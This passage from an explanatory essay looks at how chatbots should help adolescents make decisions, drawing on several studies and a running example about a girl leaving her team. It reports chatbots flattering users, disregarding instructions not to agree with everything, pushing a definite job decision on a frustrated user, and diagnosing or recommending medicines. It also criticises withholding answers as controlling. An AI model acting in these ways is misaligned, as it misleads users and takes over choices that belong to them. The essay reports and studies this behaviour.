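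This was the only one of 32 such associations that held up, and indecisiveness may be the cause rather than the effect, since indecisive people give an agent more occasions to ask again. The association in the student sample was weaker and could have been due to chance. Still, it is a reason to let Sofia say "I don't know yet". If nothing forces her to choose before the season ends, the assistant could suggest a date for returning to the question without pressing her further. The trial also suggests that a good set of questions on paper may help her as much as a chatbot does.

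Nepal and colleagues also found that instructions about manner had little effect. In the larger sample, the agent was told not to agree with everything and to ask gently challenging questions, but it praised people in 52% of its messages and challenged them in 1.2%. The amount of praise had no reliable link with how people fared. The agent mostly obeyed a limit on reply length, which is easy to check. A developer who wants an assistant to scaffold decisions should therefore write rules with countable requirements, such as one counterargument per conversation, and then count how often the assistant meets them.

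### A warm manner and a free choice

People can easily mistake a chatbot's warmth for support. In *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, read two chatbot conversations about a pupil whose project group had ignored their ideas. In the relational version, the chatbot said that it cared and would always be there to listen. In the transparent version, it said that AI has no feelings and spoke about students in general.

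Of the adolescents who expressed a view, 67% preferred the relational chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one, and the rest liked both equally. Among parents, 53% preferred the relational version and 29% the transparent one. The adolescents also rated the relational chatbot as more trustworthy and felt emotionally closer to it. Those who preferred it had poorer family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. Adolescents with the least support at home may therefore be the most drawn to a style that encourages attachment.

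Adolescents in Kim and colleagues' experiment rated the relational chatbot 0.41 points higher than the other chatbot for helpfulness on a five-point scale and 0.31 points higher for trust, but only the difference in trust was statistically reliable. Kim and colleagues describe the two styles as similarly helpful, but the larger gap in helpfulness means that this may not be true. The adolescents also read conversations rather than having them, so the experiment does not show which style they would come to rely on.

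In both conversations, the chatbot encouraged the pupil to speak to the group and did not ask what else the pupil could do. A chatbot that says it has no feelings can therefore take over as much of a decision as a friendly one. The scaffolding reply to Sofia would work in either style, and a lonely pupil might be safer with the less friendly version.

Adolescents who were asked to design an assistant wanted one that left the choice to them. *From Efficiency to Meaning* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops with 23 Americans aged 14 to 17, who imagined that their mother had coeliac disease and then that they had similar symptoms themselves. The teenagers wanted AI to explain the illness, suggest several next steps and help them work out how to raise a worry with an adult. They also wanted to decide when to use it, and a few saw no need for it in a conversation with their mother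 or a doctor.

These preferences fit the scaffolding reply better than the other two. However, the participants came from summer programmes on subjects such as healthcare careers and computer science, and they had time to reflect while planning for a hypothetical illness. A tired pupil who wants to stop worrying at midnight may prefer to be given an answer.

### What chatbots do by default

When Neugnot-Cerioli consulted AI companies about adolescents, their product teams repeatedly asked when a model should answer directly and when it should help users reason for themselves. Tests of models suggest that developers had not settled the question. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models from 2025 and earlier with 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours. Another model scored each reply, starting at 10 points and deducting some for faults. The table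 gives average scores for the four behaviours most relevant to decisions.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user wrote | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving important decisions to the user | Make a major life decision for me, and I will act on it | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Guide me through a problem without telling me the answer | 33.5% |
| Asking clarifying questions | An open question that left out something crucial | 24.2% |
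| Respecting the user's values | A choice between an odd preference, such as for palindromes, and ordinary benefits, such as money | 42.1% |

Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on leaving important decisions to users, compared with 42.5% for Google's, 30.3% for Meta's, 26.1% for OpenAI's and 17.8% for xAI's. Models from the same company could differ greatly. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8%, while its GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. The typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended something.

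Anthropic's models scored lowest on respecting unusual values, at 25.1%. A chatbot can therefore decline to make Sofia's decision and still steer her towards what most people would want. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank models, partly because people disagree about what supporting a user's agency means. A model may lose points for giving a reasoned recommendation to someone who asked for one, although the third step of the procedure calls for such a recommendation.

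*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is a newer set of tests that uses longer conversations. It tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, in conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. Another model then judged whether each conversation contained a helpful behaviour or avoided a harmful one. In conversations judged on whether models gave people the context and trade-offs they need to decide for themselves, the models showed the helpful behaviours 47% of the time and avoided the harmful ones 26% of the time. On criteria adapted from *HumanAgencyBench*, the figures were 73% and 46%. Since the criteria and conversations had changed, these figures do not show that models improved after 2025.

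An assistant can start by supporting a decision and end up making it. In one conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a secure but stagnant job against a better one in another city, far from family and friends. The model suggested a way to compare the jobs and asked useful questions. But when the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." The user challenged this, and the model admitted that it had been too certain and went back to the trade-offs, but a less persistent user might have turned down the job.

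Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also report that models suggested small steps to try alone less often to teenagers than to adults, a difference of 26.7 percentage points. But each criterion had only 30 conversations per age group, so this gap amounts to eight conversations. Across all the criteria on handing over one's thinking, the models showed helpful behaviours slightly more often with teenagers. The evidence that chatbots scaffold adolescents less than adults is therefore weak. Scaffolding is also hard to judge. When several experts reviewed the same conversations on four criteria, they agreed least about scaffolded learning.

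Some companies have built products meant to hold back answers. Sturgeon and colleagues mention educational assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues note that some products have modes for learning or children. Neither set of scores covers these modes. The ImpactBench team tested models through developer interfaces, which do not include those modes.

Even a good learning mode might do little for Sofia. In the Turkish mathematics experiment, the tutor's hints prevented nearly all of the harm, but the tutor had correct solutions to work from, and Sofia's question about leaving a team has no correct solution. She would also have to turn the mode on, and she may not think of this decision as something to learn about.

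### When holding back is a mistake

Refusing to answer can be controlling. If Sofia asks for an opinion and a chatbot insists that she work it out alone, it imposes independence on her, much as Marta's parents imposed it on Marta. The procedure avoids most of this problem if the assistant explains why it is asking questions, lets her skip them and gives its opinion when she wants it. The assistant should answer factual questions immediately, such as how many sessions she would miss by leaving in March, because she gains nothing by guessing first.

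But if Sofia can skip the questions, she may skip them every time. In *To Trust or to Think*, people tended to handle bad advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy hard thinking gained the most from forcing, but they liked it less than getting the advice immediately. A company that makes its chatbot more demanding may also lose users to one that doesn't, especially because users tend to rate conversations highly even when they give up some of their own judgement in them.

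Buçinca and colleagues suggest using friction only where it is likely to improve the decision. For adolescents, it would make more sense to use it where practice is valuable and mistakes do little harm. Sofia might agree in advance to think first about one decision a week, as she accepts volleyball drills she doesn't enjoy. This would not work for a pupil who refuses from the start, and such pupils may need the practice most.

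An assistant should give direct advice in an emergency. Suppose Sofia adds that she hit her head in training yesterday, still feels sick and has a match tonight. The assistant should tell her not to play, to tell an adult and to get medical help now, and leave the question of her future on the team for later. It can do this without diagnosing her or recommending medicines. The adolescents in the workshops wanted something similar, since they preferred AI to send them to a doctor rather than confirm a diagnosis. ImpactBench suggests that models often go further than this. They avoided harmful behaviours in only 35% of the conversations that tested for them on physical health, mostly because they made diagnoses or recommended medicines.

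When a danger is less obvious, the assistant needs to ask a question first. If a teenager writes that her coach is "horrible", she could mean that he never picks her or that he is hurting players, and an assistant that started by discussing her options might not find out which.

The assistant may also not know that she is 16, or that she asked another chatbot last month whether to leave a choir. Her age matters less for the first three steps of the procedure than for judging when a parent or another adult should become involved. In those steps, the assistant responds to what she writes, and a 40-year-old thinking of leaving a choir could use the same help.

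To give less help next time, an assistant has to know what happened before. One that remembers earlier conversations could keep track, but its record of a teenager's doubts and quarrels would be sensitive and would leave out decisions she made elsewhere. The assistant could instead ask how she handled her last decision of this kind. It might be more reliable for Sofia to keep a short list of her decisions, with what she expected and what happened, and show it to the assistant only when she wants to.

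### Limits set by parents and schools

Parents and teachers can also limit what adolescents ask. Sofia's parents might set a rule that she makes up her own mind about the team before asking a chatbot what she has missed. If they explain that they want her to practise weighing decisions, and let her argue for exceptions, the rule gives her structure without much pressure. The children in the painting study stayed engaged when adults gave reasons for the rules, and Sofia may likewise accept the limit more willingly if she understands it.

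A parental ban on chatbots for personal advice would prevent substitution, but it would also take away the scaffolding reply. The teenager might then ask a friend who tells her what to do, or ask a chatbot in secret. A ban makes more sense when it is short and has a clear purpose, as when a teacher has pupils compare two courses on paper before they may use AI. It also suits younger children who cannot yet judge the answers.

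A third possibility is for her parents to read her conversations. This could reveal a danger, such as a crash diet, that a rule about decisions would miss. But they could not tell from a transcript whether she had deferred to the advice or thought about it for a week. She would also lose a private place to think before she spoke to them, which matters most in families where parents take over decisions. In the study of Hong Kong students, parents' checking up had no effect on how far the students' needs were satisfied, so monitoring may do less harm than one might fear. But those students were about 18, and ordinary checking up is less intrusive than reading everything a daughter writes when she is unsure.

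Theories of parental mediation, or how parents manage their children's media use, distinguish between restricting use, discussing it, and using the technology together. According to one such theory, described by Fan and colleagues, the reasons parents give matter more than how much they restrict. There is little evidence on AI. In a study of Chinese middle-school pupils, those who discussed AI with their families more strongly endorsed ethical principles for it, but so did those who used it independently. The study did not test whether pupils made better decisions.

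Rules at home and at school may also affect each other. Fan and colleagues set out three possibilities, which a simple model can express:

R = a + b × F + c × S + d × (F × S)

Family and school support for autonomy could combine in three ways to affect how responsibly an adolescent uses AI. Their effects may simply add up, each may work better when the other is strong, or support in one place may partly make up for its absence in the other. Fan and colleagues report that most current guidance assumes the second. None of the 46 studies they reviewed measured both a family and a school influence in the same people, so no one can yet say which is right.

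Clear rules may not help everyone equally. Fan and colleagues describe research in which students who used AI reflectively felt less like impostors in their studies, while those who used it unreflectively felt more like impostors. Both patterns were stronger among students who thought the rules were clear. A pupil who already relies on AI may therefore need help changing the habit as well as a clear statement that it breaks the rules.

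Parents and teachers can give some of this help more easily than a chatbot. They may remember that Sofia nearly left the team last year and was glad she stayed, and they will see whether she spends her free evenings studying. If she talks to them, they can ask her a month later whether things turned out as she expected, and leave more of the next decision to her.
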